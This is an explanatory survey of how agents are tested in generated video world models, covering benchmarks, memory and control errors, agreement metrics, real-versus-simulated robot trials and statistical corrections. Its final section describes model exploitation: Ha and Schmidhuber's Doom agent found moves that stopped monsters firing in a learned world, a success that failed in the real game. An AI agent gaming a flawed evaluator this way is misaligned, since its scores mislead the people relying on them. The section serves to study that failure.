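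*WorldMark* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines timing more closely. It ran ten models on 500 cases of 20, 40 or 60 seconds, with an adapter for each model so that all received equivalent commands. After each change of command, it measured how long the new movement took to reach half the model's normal sustained speed, how much of the movement was in the commanded direction, and whether it continued steadily. Some models kept turning for seconds after the command had changed to walking straight. Others followed movement commands almost perfectly but barely responded to turning commands, so any agent in such a world would seem unable to find a door on its left.

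A tester also can't pick a responsive world by its looks. In WorldMark, the model with the best-looking frames ranked last for moving in the commanded direction and for speed of response. *World-In-World*, which tests agents that use a world model to plan ahead, found that controllability mattered more for success than visual quality did.

*iWorld-Bench* (Fang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) has broader coverage but shorter runs. It tests 14 models on 4,900 tasks, built from 2,100 videos filmed from the viewpoints of pedestrians, vehicles, drones and robots. It uses a common code for 81 basic motions to give the same task to models that take text, keys or camera paths. Its nine measures cover picture quality, action following and memory. According to the comparison in WorldRoamBench, most of the clips last five to ten seconds, so they can't show what happens to a door that has been out of view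 for half a minute.

### Whether the door is still there

The cause of a failure can also be hard to identify in memory tests. A simple test sends the camera out and back and compares frames at matching times, such as two seconds after the start and two seconds before the end. If the model moves the camera out quickly and back slowly, those frames show different places, and the model appears to have lost a scene that the camera hadn't reached. Xu, Sui and colleagues criticise iWorld-Bench for this, and Xu, Lin and colleagues make the same objection. WorldMark therefore pairs frames by how far the view has moved. WorldRoamBench builds one 3D point cloud from the outward trip and another from the return, then checks how well they fit together.

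As runs get longer, the world models' memory declines much more than their response to keys. In WorldRoamBench, the twelve models' average memory score fell from 65.4 in runs of up to 15 seconds to 41.3 in runs of more than 30 seconds, while their average action score fell only from 82.6 to 79.6. LingBot-World is among the best at responding to keys and among the worst at memory. If an agent fails late in a run, after turning back to look for something, lost scenery is therefore a more likely cause than unresponsive keys.

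The memory score compares shapes in the scene as a whole. It would barely change if a blue door turned brown or a mushroom vanished from a wood, though either change could determine whether the agent completes its task. The score can also be too high. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that a model that simply stores old views passes a return test even when the world should have changed. If the agent picks the mushroom, walks away and comes back to find it growing there again, the model still passes.

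### Errors that help the agent

A world model's errors can also make failures look like successes. Suppose a robot's gripper closes a centimetre to the side of a cup. In a real kitchen, the cup stays on the table. A world model trained mostly on recordings of successful grasps may instead show the cup rising with the gripper. This raises $g$ in the formula, and the agent gets credit for a grasp it missed.

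The same survey describes a robotics benchmark, MiraBench, that tests for this. It gives a model actions that should fail and checks whether the model shows them succeeding. A model may also be able to depict only some kinds of failure. If it never shows a cup slipping, for example, a test in its world can't show that an agent's grip is too loose. *PlayWorld* (2026), a study of a robot world model, compared the failures that people identified in real and generated trials, and found that its baseline models reproduced only a narrow set.

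Flaws in the generated world can also affect navigation results. The mechanics score in the table covers collisions, objects passing through one another, deformation and gravity. Every open model scored below 8 in first-person view, and Genie 3 scored 61.5. An agent that walks straight into the cabin and comes out on the far side has taken a short cut that solid walls would have blocked. Xu, Sui and colleagues noticed that Genie 3 passes through walls less often when the view includes a held object, such as a cup or a weapon. A tester could include one in the opening picture, but the pattern also suggests that whether Genie 3's walls are solid depends partly on what kind of video the scene resembles.

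Errors in the generated world that help the agent are easier to overlook, because testers usually investigate failures. If a tester checks every failed rollout for a vanished door but never checks whether the agent went through a wall in the successful ones, the tester will correct the score only upward.

### Agents as the players

Prepared key sequences are a fair way to measure how a world responds to keys, but a poor way to compare worlds on a long task. If holding W for one second moves the viewpoint one metre in one model and two metres in another, the same sequence can take it to the door in one world and well past it in the other. An agent can adjust for this difference by walking until it sees that it has reached the door.

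*PlayWorld* (2026), a benchmark by Ding and colleagues that shares only its name with the robot study, compares interactive video world models by having agents play in them. The agents pursue long-horizon objectives, which take many actions to reach. This is closer to how a tester would use such a world, because the agent can change which keys it presses while the objective stays the same.

It also means that the result belongs to a pairing. An agent that is good at compensating for late turns will make a sluggish world look better than a clumsy agent would. With several agents in several worlds, one can separate these effects roughly by writing the success of agent $i$ in world $j$ as

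$$S_{ij} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + \gamma_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average, $\alpha_i$ is how much better or worse agent $i$ does across all the worlds, $\beta_j$ is how much easier or harder world $j$ is for all the agents, and $\gamma_{ij}$ is the fit between that agent and that world. If an agent fails in one world where other agents succeed, but succeeds elsewhere, the likely cause is a mismatch such as an unfamiliar mouse sensitivity. An agent that fails everywhere probably lacks the skill, unless the worlds share a defect, which they might because developers train many of them on similar kinds of video.

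### Controls that divide the blame

A tester with only one world and one agent can still learn a good deal by giving the controls to another player. The most useful comparison is a person with the same screen, controls and timing. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes such a trial, in which a person tried to build a three-by-three wall of planks in generated versions of Minecraft. Earlier world models changed the item in the player's hand and added structures the player had never built, errors that came from the models and not from the player's lack of skill.

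People are an imperfect basis for comparison because they need practice with the world's particular controls and remember what they saw far longer than an agent with four seconds of frames. If people succeed and the agent fails, the task was possible, but the agent may have failed because of its short memory rather than its steering.

Players with no skill are at the other extreme. One presses nothing, which shows how often the view drifts up to the door without input. Another presses random keys, which shows how often a player would reach the door by chance. If the door is straight ahead, it's worth adding a player that only holds W, because a success that this player can match isn't evidence that the agent used what it saw.

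Replaying an agent's recorded keys separates its choices from the luck of a particular run. The tester restarts from the same picture and sends the failed rollout's keys 20 times, and the model draws new noise each time. If 12 of the replays reach the door, the keys were reasonable and the original failure was largely bad luck. If none does, either the keys were wrong or the world consistently fails to respond to them. Keys that worked for a person can help decide which. But a low success rate in replays doesn't prove that the world is broken, because a fixed sequence can't correct for small differences between runs as an agent would.

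The tester can also apply WorldRoamBench's method to the agent's own rollouts by estimating the camera's movement and comparing it with the logged keys. This would show when the agent pressed the key for a right turn but the view turned left. It wouldn't detect a missing door, and errors in the estimated movement would look like errors in the world.

### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented. Each is the number of rollouts, out of 100, in which the player reached the blue door.

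| Player | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Practised person | 90 | 50 |
| Agent | 45 | 40 |
| Random keys | 5 | 15 |
| No keys | 0 | 20 |

The agent does slightly better in World A, but its failures there are mostly its own, since a person reached the door twice as often. In World B even a practised person failed half the time, and a player who pressed nothing arrived in 20 rollouts. One way to allow for both is to ask how far the agent gets from the best unskilled player towards the person:

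$$\frac{45-5}{90-5} \approx 0.47 \quad\text{in World A}, \qquad \frac{40-20}{50-20} \approx 0.67 \quad\text{in World B}.$$

By this measure, the agent comes closer to a person in the world where its raw score is lower. The calculation assumes that the agent benefits from accidental arrivals as often as the idle player does, which may be wrong. With 100 rollouts per player, the figure for World B also has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, so a real study would need several hundred rollouts per player to establish that the agent's relative performance differed between the two worlds.

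### What happens when broken runs are left out

Scoring only the rollouts in which the world didn't break excludes failures that the agent couldn't avoid, but it can also exclude the harder tasks.

In another invented case, 50 rollouts start near the door and 50 start behind the cabin. In a world that never broke, the agent would succeed in 80 per cent of the near starts and 20 per cent of the far ones, or 50 per cent overall. The actual world breaks in 10 per cent of the near rollouts and 60 per cent of the far ones, because the far ones take longer and keep the door out of view. That leaves 45 unbroken near rollouts with 36 successes, and 20 unbroken far ones with 4. If the tester counts every broken rollout as a failure, the agent scores 40 per cent, which is too low. If the tester drops the broken rollouts, it scores 40 out of 65, or 62 per cent, which is too high.

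Scoring the near and far starts separately and then averaging the two scores recovers the 50 per cent, but only if, among rollouts with the same start, breakage is unrelated to how well the agent was doing. Often the two are related. If an agent wanders, the world has more time to drift, and if it looks around more, the door has more chances to disappear. Once the broken rollouts are excluded, two agents may no longer have faced the same set of tasks.

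WorldRoamBench shows how large the effect can be in real data. In third-person view, it rejects runs in which the character disappears, jumps to another place or becomes impossible to track. Genie 3 passed this check in 84 per cent of runs, and Tencent's HY-World 1.5 in 40 per cent. Their average scores across action, picture quality, physics and memory are close, at 73.8 and 70.7. WorldRoamBench multiplies each average by the share of runs that passed, which gives 61.9 and 28.1.

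That penalty makes sense for rating the world, but in a rating of the agent it would count the world's defects against the agent. It is better to report how many rollouts the tester excluded and the agent's score with and without them. Someone who doesn't know whether the agent succeeded should decide which worlds broke, using the same rule for successes and failures. Otherwise the tester will tend to excuse failures and keep lucky successes.

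### Which abilities can a tester measure now?

Generated worlds can test whether an agent can navigate to something in view or seen a few seconds earlier. The better world models respond to movement keys about as well after 30 seconds as at the start, the agent can correct small errors, and a person can usually tell from the recording whether it arrived. These worlds can also test recognition if the task comes early in the run, before objects have had time to change, and if someone checks that a mushroom, for example, still looked like a mushroom when the agent chose it.

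Following instructions may be the easiest ability to isolate. The tester can change the instruction while keeping the opening picture the same, as in the Genie 2 cave, but with many rollouts for each instruction. If the agent reaches the door it was sent to far more often than the other one, and the instruction wasn't in the world model's prompt, the world model can't have caused the difference.

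Failures on long tasks are harder to attribute. The generated world's memory declines sharply within a minute, and a task that requires the agent to return to several places depends on the world preserving all of them. Even if a world could run for ten minutes, a failure at that point would have too many possible causes for the success rate to show much about the agent.

Models are even less reliable at following exact rules. In *State World Models*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2026) built 50 pairs of cases with the same opening picture and the same action, but a different hidden fact that should change the outcome. For example, a locked chest should open only if the player has a key. The text prompt gave the model both the rule and the hidden fact. The best of eleven video models showed the right ending in 66 per cent of individual clips, but got both endings right in only 32 per cent of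 pairs. The best of seven interactive world models got both right in 26 per cent. An agent trying to learn the rule about keys in such a world would often see evidence against it.

Ordinary program code can apply the rules in place of the video model. When Zhang and colleagues had a program decide each outcome and a video model draw it, success on the pairs rose to 92 per cent. *WorldRuler* (2026) similarly records the state that the rules depend on and uses that record to constrain later video. But the video often doesn't match what the program decided. Luo and colleagues describe PROWBench, a test of ten such methods in which the rate of successful interactions ranged from 38 to 73 per cent.

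Genie 3 has trouble rendering text, so a tester who wants to measure reading has to put a sign's words in Genie 3's prompt and have a person confirm that the sign is readable before the agent starts. This would test whether the agent can read that sign, but not whether it can find its way by the incidental writing on a real street.

Dealing with other agents is the hardest ability to test. Luo and colleagues report results from MultiWorldBench, which compares generated multiplayer worlds with the Minecraft engine across ten capabilities. The engine averaged 91.7 out of 100, so the tests can be passed, but the best generated world averaged 21.4. No generated system scored above 8 on keeping the state of the world from one moment to the next. If an agent in such a world fails to hand a tool to its partner, the tool may have disappeared, or the partner may be seeing a different scene.

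## Do scores in a generated world predict performance elsewhere?

To find out directly, researchers can run the same agent from matching starting points in a generated environment and in the place it imitates, then compare the success rates. The best evidence of this kind comes from robots. A robot's policy also chooses its actions from images and an instruction, but it sends motor commands instead of pressing keys. Researchers can lay out the same objects on a real table and repeat a robot's trial there, which they can't do for SIMA 2's landscape with the red mushroom.

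### Eight policies on a real and a generated table

The Gemini Robotics Team (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, checked a video model's predictions against more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots. The team trained Veo 2, Google's text-to-video model, further on robot recordings. The resulting world model uses the robot's next positions and images of the scene to generate the frames that should follow. The robot has four cameras, one overhead, one at the side and one on each wrist, so the model generates all four views together.

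The team tested eight versions of the policy Gemini Robotics On-Device, which outputs one second of movement at a time. The five tasks included putting a brown bar into the top pocket of a lunch bag. They varied the object positions, clutter, background and instruction, which sometimes contained typing errors or was in another language, to make 80 combinations of scene and instruction. For each combination, the world model received the first images from the robot's real cameras, and the policy then acted in the generated frames for eight seconds. People watched the videos and recorded success or failure.

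The world model ranked the eight policies accurately, and its predicted success rates rose roughly in line with the real ones but were lower. An engineer could therefore use the world model to choose between two versions of the policy, but not to forecast how often the chosen version would succeed on a real robot. One plausible cause of the low predictions is that the model's errors spoil attempts that would have worked. The team shows a clip in which a new object appears out of nowhere while the gripper is handling another, and lists contact with small objects as a remaining difficulty.

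Even the real success rates are estimates. With one trial for each of the 80 combinations, a rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 5.6 percentage points, so the real trials couldn't reliably distinguish two policies whose success rates differ by three or four points. The accurate ranking is mainly evidence that scores in the world model reflect larger differences between policies.

### Two measures of agreement

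Most of these studies report the Pearson correlation, $r$, between predicted and real success rates. It is 1 when the points lie exactly on any rising straight line, so a simulator that halves every success rate still gets a correlation of 1.

A second measure checks the order of the policies. The mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, comes from *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, an earlier study of robot tests in conventional simulators. If $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$, and there are $n$ policies, then

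$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\,V_{ij}, \qquad V_{ij} = \begin{cases}|R_i - R_j| & \text{if the simulator misorders } i \text{ and } j,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The MMRV is the average, over all policies, of each policy's worst ranking mistake against any other. The size of a mistake is the difference between the two policies' real performance, so putting a poor policy above an excellent one counts for much more than swapping two nearly equal ones.

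Here is an example with invented figures:

| Policy | Real success | Predicted success | Worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

The simulator correctly ranks A first but ranks C above B, even though B's real rate is 0.10 higher. The MMRV is $(0 + 0.10 + 0.10)/3 \approx 0.067$, and the correlation is 0.87. Both figures look good, although the simulator reverses the order of two of the three policies and underestimates every rate by 15 to 30 percentage points.

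The MMRV also depends on how much the policies' real success rates differ. If they all lie within five percentage points of one another, the MMRV can't exceed 0.05, even for a simulator that ranks the policies in exactly the reverse order, so a low value is impressive only if the real rates differ widely.

### Changing the scene

The Gemini Robotics Team also tested scenes unlike those in the training data. An image-editing model altered the overhead picture, and a version of Veo 2 generated matching views for the other three cameras. The team then recreated the edited scenes with real objects as closely as it could and ran the real robot in them.

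There were four kinds of change: a coloured cloth behind the objects, a small soft toy on the table, a large soft toy, and an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle, such as a pink kitchen brush. The world model predicted that the toys would reduce the performance of the best policy in ordinary scenes the least, the cloth more, and the unfamiliar object the most. The real results largely matched these predictions, with an MMRV of 0.06 and a correlation of 0.86, though a correlation across so few conditions is imprecise. Still, this test is more demanding than ranking policies in familiar scenes, because the world model had to predict the effect of things the policy had not encountered before.

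The team then compared five policies within each kind of change. The predictions tracked the real results well for the cloth and the toys. With unfamiliar objects, all five policies did badly in reality, so there was little difference between them for the world model to predict.

The generated videos also showed how the policy failed. When told to put the pink brush in the bowl, the robot went for a banana, a more familiar object. A success rate alone would not distinguish this mistake from a clumsy grip, which needs a different remedy.

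### Unsafe acts found in generated scenes

Some tests are too dangerous to run on a real robot until someone has a good idea of what it will do. The Gemini Robotics Team used the world model to look for such cases. It generated pairs of pictures and requests, and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept only those in which the scene contained a hazard, the safe course depended on both the picture and the request, and the request left something open, such as which bottle to pick up. The team left out obviously dangerous requests, such as pouring bleach on an electronic device, because a filter can reject those without running the policy.

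In one generated scene, a person's hand was near a red block and the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" The robot's gripper touched the hand. In another, a pair of scissors lay on an open laptop. The robot was told to close the laptop and closed it on the scissors, which could have broken the screen. When the team recreated both scenes with real props, the real robot did the same things.

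The team gives only examples, not rates, so we don't know how many of the dangers in generated scenes would have been false alarms, or how many real dangers the world model missed. In a safety test, a missed danger is much more serious than a false alarm, because a false alarm only leads to one careful trial with props, while a missed danger gives the tester no reason to run that trial. The method is therefore good for finding dangerous behaviour, but finding none is weak evidence that the agent is safe.

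### What other robot studies found

*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest agreement between scores in a generated world and performance on real robots. The study ran eight policies from RoboArena, a benchmark of real robot trials, in a world model for 30 seconds at a time, starting from the benchmark's opening pictures. Over 4,186 rollouts, the policies' average scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the real leaderboard.

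Part of this success may come from how Jeon and colleagues scored the runs. Their model judge gave each attempt 0 to 5 points for progress. It checked the wrist camera's view for world-model errors, which are most common there, and judged progress from the fixed cameras. A policy that picked up the right object thus kept some credit even if the object then vanished. When they counted only success or failure, the rank correlation, which compares the order of the policies, fell from 0.970 to 0.922. With eight policies, swapping about two more pairs of neighbours in the ranking would cause the same drop.

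Jeon and colleagues also edited the opening pictures so that the robot appeared to be in extreme places, including a spacecraft, an underwater station and a mine tunnel. The scores there had a correlation of 0.970 with the same leaderboard, and they suggest using the method to test policies before deployment in such places. But the leaderboard comes from ordinary rooms, and no robot was tested in the extreme places. The result shows that the ranking hardly changed with the scenery, which would also happen if the world model changed the laboratory's appearance but kept its physics.

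*PlayWorld*, the study of a robot world model, compared the most policies. It ran each of 18 policies 20 times on a real robot and 50 times in the world model, and found a correlation of 0.88 between the two sets of success rates. Chance probably explains some of the shortfall from 1, because a success rate from 20 trials can easily be ten percentage points off. If the policies' true success rates had a standard deviation of 25 points, even a perfect world model would reach a correlation of only about 0.9 with these numbers of trials. So 0.88 from 18 policies may be at least as good a result as 0.989 from eight policies with hundreds of rollouts each.

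The *PlayWorld* model was trained on 30 hours of a robot playing with objects unsupervised, often missing or dropping them. Models trained only on human demonstrations did worse. Their most common error was to show a success that the robot's actions would not have produced.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BridgeV2W*, found the same bias in their own world model, which was trained mostly on successful demonstrations and sometimes predicted more success than the real robot achieved. To find out why, they took a sequence of actions that grasps an object correctly and shifted the actions sideways. When the shift was small, the model still generated a successful grasp where the real robot would have missed, in effect correcting the policy's mistake.

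Chen and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.84, but they compared only three policies on four tasks. For closing a drawer, the policies were ranked correctly and the correlation was 0.98. For putting a bottle on a plate, the correlation was 0.66 and the MMRV was 0.133. These single-task figures are weak evidence, because a random ranking of three policies is correct one time in six, and three pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers have a correlation above 0.94 about one time in nine.

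In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) tested four types of policy on four tasks, such as threading a rope through clips and putting a mug on a plate. They also tested copies of the policies saved partway through training. Scores in their simulator correlated strongly with real scores on every task, but were slightly too high on three. The test was easier because the 20 starting positions for each task came from the range on which the simulator had trained, and because half-trained policies are often much worse than finished ones, which made some of the differences large and easier to detect.

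### When the error depends on the policy

If every predicted rate is 20 points too low, the ranking of policies stays the same. An error that differs from one policy to another can change the ranking, and Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) found a large one in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*. They compared their world model with LIBERO, a conventional simulator, rather than with a real robot. They first tested a policy that had supplied some of the world model's training data, then added random noise to its actions to produce unfamiliar behaviour.

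| Policy | Success in LIBERO | Success in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| Original (average of four groups of tasks) | 67% | 42% |
| With a little noise | 9% | 50% |
| With more noise | 6% | 28% |
| With the most noise | 0% | 12% |

The world model underestimated the original policy and overestimated all three noisy ones. Quevedo and colleagues conclude that it preserves relative rankings. It does so within each of their two experiments, correctly ordering the three noisy policies in one and the original policy's scores on the four groups of tasks in the other. But when the two experiments are combined, as in the table, the world model predicts a 50 per cent success rate for a policy that actually succeeds 9 per cent of the time, and only 42 per cent for one that succeeds 67 per cent of the time. The MMRV for the four policies is 0.29. The two predicted rates are within sampling error of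 each other, but a useful simulator should easily separate policies whose real success rates differ by 58 points.

The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* concludes that how well scores in a simulator agree with performance elsewhere depends on which policies are tested. A simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new situations. This matters for SIMA 2 because testers will often want to compare an agent before and after training, or agents from two companies, and these may behave quite differently.

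How researchers calculate agreement also affects the result. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) ran three policies in five world models using WorldGym, a benchmark that grew out of Quevedo and colleagues' work and uses real robots as its reference. There are 17 tasks with ten starting pictures each, and a model judges each 40-frame run from its first, middle and last frames. Researchers can calculate the correlation across the 17 tasks for each policy, or pool all 51 pairs of policy and task. Pooling gives more data points but mixes differences between tasks with differences between policies. A world model that reflects which tasks are hard could therefore get a good pooled correlation even if its scores don't distinguish the three policies.

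*GigaWorld-1* (2026) examined how a world model's design affects its reliability, using seven models, eight tasks and more than 324,000 rollouts. Reliability depended on the training data, how the model represents actions and its memory, among other things. A high correlation for one world model is therefore weak evidence about another, such as Genie 3, which learned from different data and responds to different controls.

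| Study | Reference | Policies compared | Agreement | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics Team | real robots | 8 | accurate ranking, strong correlation | too low |
| Jeon and colleagues | real leaderboard | 8 | $r$ = 0.989 | (progress scores) |
| *PlayWorld*, robot study | real robot | 18 | $r$ = 0.88 | too high in models trained on demonstrations |
| Wang and colleagues | real robot | 4 types, at several stages of training | strong correlation | slightly too high on 3 of 4 tasks |
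| Chen and colleagues | real robot | 3 | $r$ = 0.84 | sometimes too high |
| Quevedo and colleagues | conventional simulator | 1, plus 3 noisy versions | right order within each group | too low for the original, too high for the noisy versions |

The studies agree that a good world model can usually rank policies of similar kinds, but they disagree about whether its success rates are too high or too low. A tester therefore can't correct a score from Genie 3 with a rule of thumb such as "add ten points".

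### Why long runs are harder to trust

Most of these robot runs lasted between a few seconds and half a minute. A short derivation shows why length matters.

Suppose the real world and the world model have the same history, and the agent takes the same action in both. Each then has a probability distribution over the next frame. The *total variation distance* between the two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event, such as "the door is open in the next frame". Assume this distance is at most $\varepsilon$ for every history.

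Now imagine the agent acting in both worlds side by side from the same first frame. As long as the frames have been identical, the agent has the same information in both worlds, so one can let it choose the same action. A standard result in probability then allows one to draw the two next frames together in such a way that they differ with probability at most $\varepsilon$, while each still follows its own distribution. The chance that the frames stay identical for $H$ steps is at least $(1-\varepsilon)^H$. If they do, the agent succeeds in both worlds or fails in both. The two success probabilities therefore satisfy

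$$|p_{\text{real}} - p_{\text{generated}}| \;\le\; 1-(1-\varepsilon)^H \;\le\; H\varepsilon.$$

Eight seconds at 24 frames a second is 192 frames, so with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ the simple bound $H\varepsilon$ is 0.19. A success rate of 50 per cent in the generated world could then mean anything from 31 to 69 per cent in the real one. After a minute, or 1,440 frames, $H\varepsilon$ is 1.44, which rules nothing out because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The tighter expression in the middle gives 0.76, which is hardly more useful.

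The guarantee is even weaker for a comparison between two agents, because their scores can each be wrong by up to $H\varepsilon$ in opposite directions, making the difference between them wrong by up to $2H\varepsilon$. After eight seconds, the predicted rates would have to differ by more than 0.38 to guarantee that the agents are in the right order.

Real results should be much better than this bound. The bound treats two histories as permanently separated once any frame differs, even if the only difference is a leaf in the wrong shade of green and the agent walks to the mushroom just as before. A model that gets such details slightly wrong in every frame would have an $\varepsilon$ close to 1 from the start but could still be good for testing navigation. The bound also assumes that errors are never corrected, whereas an agent in a closed loop can correct its course after the view turns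 too far. It further assumes that every error pushes the success rate in the same direction, although some errors help the agent. When two agents face the same errors, much of the effect cancels in the comparison, which may be why world models are better for ranking policies than for predicting success rates.

In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, a robot has up to 600 steps, about a minute, to push a T-shaped block into place. The simulator's scores still correlated strongly with the real ones. But this simulator had to model only one table and the objects on it, and it had learned from about 600 recorded episodes of the same task. A search in the forest with the two cabins also depends on the world model's memory, which declines sharply within a minute. The robot result is therefore weak evidence that scores from a one-minute search in Genie 3 would be equally reliable.

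### From practice in a learned model to the real thing

Another way to test a generated world is to train an agent there and see whether the skill transfers elsewhere. If the generated world were badly wrong in ways that matter to the task, the skill should fail to transfer. This test doesn't show whether the agent's scores in the generated world match its scores elsewhere.

Dreamer 4, the agent in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, is the case closest to SIMA 2, because it plays Minecraft with a keyboard and mouse. It first learned by imitating recordings of the game, then practised in a world model trained on the same recordings. It obtained diamonds in Minecraft, a task that takes more than 20,000 actions, without having practised in the game itself.

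This is strong evidence that practice in a learned model can help an agent in the original game, but weaker evidence about an agent such as SIMA 2 in Genie 3. Dreamer 4 practised on the world model's compressed representations without turning them into pictures, so unlike SIMA 2, it didn't depend on the quality of generated frames. Its world model also imitated only one game and learned from recordings of it. Obtaining diamonds shows that the skill can transfer, but doesn't show how often it does.

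Wang and colleagues tried something similar with human demonstrations. People performed tasks in the generated world using a hand-held control device or a keyboard, and the researchers trained robot policies on recordings of what they did. Each policy learned from 100 demonstrations, either all generated, all real or a mixture. For one common type of policy, the average score was 87.9 per cent with generated demonstrations and 90.3 per cent with real ones. For another, the scores were 76.2 and 73.6 per cent. Wang and colleagues call the performance comparable across the board, which fits these two policies but not a third, $\pi_{0.5}$, which scored 73.1 per cent with generated demonstrations and 88.8 per cent with real ones. Each real-world result comes from only ten trials per task, so small differences in either direction mean little.

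### Correcting many generated runs with a few real ones

If researchers can run a few real trials, they can combine that small, accurate test with a large, biased one in simulation. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) do this with prediction-powered inference in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*.

The tester picks $n$ starting situations at random and runs the policy from each one twice, once in reality and once in the simulator. Let $Y_i$ be the real result (1 for success, 0 for failure) and $f_i$ the simulated result from the matching start. The tester also runs $N$ further simulations, with results $f'_j$. The estimate of the real success rate is

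$$\hat\mu = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f'_j}_{\text{many simulated runs}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)}_{\text{correction from the pairs}}.$$

The first term is precise but biased, and the second measures that bias and removes it. The estimate is correct on average however bad the simulator is, as long as the tester draws the starts at random from the situations they care about.

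Suppose an agent succeeds in 45 per cent of 1,000 generated runs. In 50 paired trials, it succeeds 30 times in reality and 24 times in the generated world. The correction is $(30-24)/50 = 0.12$, so the estimate is 57 per cent. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

How much the 1,000 generated runs help depends on whether the two results in each pair tend to match. The squared standard error is approximately

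$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y-f)}{n} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(f)}{N}.$$

If 42 of the 50 pairs match, the standard error is 5.6 percentage points, compared with 6.9 for the 50 real trials alone. The tester would need about 76 real trials to get 5.6 points without the simulator. If only 32 pairs match, the correction is still 0.12 and the estimate is still right on average, but the standard error rises to 8.5 points, so the tester would do better to use the 50 real trials alone.

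The method saves trials only if the world model can help predict whether a policy will succeed from a particular starting position. A model may correctly show that one policy succeeds more often than another and still be unable to do this, so a high correlation between policies' average scores is not enough. When real and simulated results vary about equally, the correlation between them across starting positions has to exceed roughly 0.5 before the simulations help.

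Badithela and colleagues tested the method with a conventional physics simulator and found that it reduced the number of real trials needed by 20 to 25 per cent. This reduction is modest, and it may differ with a world model. They also describe a case in which the simulator was too inaccurate to help. Their confidence intervals remain valid with few trials, which matters because most studies in the field report only 20 to 40 per policy. The main benefit is a success rate for the real world, with a stated margin of error, instead of a score that holds only in the simulator.

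A correction for the world model's error applies only to the policy it was measured on. In Quevedo and colleagues' experiments, the error was about 25 points in one direction for the original policy and 41 points in the other for a slightly noisy version of it. Applying the original policy's correction to the noisy version would make the estimate worse. Each new or substantially retrained agent therefore needs its own paired trials.

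The same design would work for an agent that uses a keyboard and mouse. A tester could take screenshots at random points in a conventional game and use each as the opening picture for a world model that accepts images, such as Genie 4. The agent would then receive the same instruction in the game and in the generated copy. In the game, a program could check the stored state to see whether the agent had succeeded. The tester would have to match the mouse sensitivity and timing, and keep runs within Genie 4's limit of about a minute. The result would show how well scores in Genie 4 predict scores in that game. It could not be used to correct scores from the landscape with the red mushroom, because that landscape has no conventional game version in which to test the agent.

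## Can an agent succeed through the world model's errors?

In 2018 Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs in a learned imitation of Doom. In their first attempts, the agent found ways to move that stopped the monsters from firing, which no movement can do in the real game. This is *model exploitation*, meaning success in a world model that depends on the model's errors and would not occur in the environment the model imitates.

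### The Doom experiment

The scenario puts the player at one end of a room and monsters at the other. The monsters throw fireballs, and the player can move left or right. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). An average of 750 counts as solving the task.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 runs of a player acting at random. One network learned from these runs to compress each frame to 64 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next frame's 64 numbers and whether the player dies. The agent was only a weighted sum with 1,088 adjustable weights. An evolutionary algorithm ran many variants of those weights in the learned world, kept the ones that survived longest and generated new variants near them.

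In some rollouts, the agent's movements kept the monsters from firing. In others, they made a fireball go out as it began to form. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that an agent trained this way usually finds situations where the model's predictions are wrong because they are unlike those in the recordings.

They then varied the model's *temperature*, which controls how random its predictions are, and trained an agent at each setting:

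| Temperature | Average score in the learned world | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random policy, for comparison | – | 210 |

At the lowest temperature, the agent almost always survived the full minute in the learned world but lasted five and a half seconds in the real game. That is slightly worse than acting at random, though with 100 runs the difference could be due to chance.

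To see why randomness helped, suppose the model gives a monster a 10 per cent chance of firing at the next step and a 90 per cent chance of not firing. In the usual method, sampling at temperature $\tau$ raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales them to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.1, the chance of firing falls to about one in 3.5 billion. At 1.15, it rises to about 13 per cent. The agent trained at 0.1 therefore faced monsters that never fired whatever it did, so it had no reason to learn to dodge and needed no trick to survive.

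A higher temperature also makes tricks less reliable. A movement that puts out a fireball under the model's most likely prediction may fail under a less likely one, so dodging becomes the better strategy. But if the temperature is too high, fireballs move so erratically that the agent sometimes dies through bad luck and struggles to learn anything. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify 1.15 as the best setting only by running the agents in the real game, because scores in the learned world were highest at 0.10.

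### Access to the model's hidden state

Besides the compressed frame, the Doom agent received the *hidden state* of the second network, the internal memory from which that network computes its predictions. SIMA 2 lacks this advantage. Ha and Schmidhuber compare it to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. The agent could adjust its movements directly to the internal values that came before a fireball.

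An agent that receives only frames can't read those values, so it has less information for finding a trick. But a frames-as-state model generates the next frame mostly from recent frames, which the agent has also seen. An agent trained by trial and error also doesn't need to work out why a trick succeeds. If doors open more often when the agent approaches them at an angle, training will reinforce approaching at an angle.

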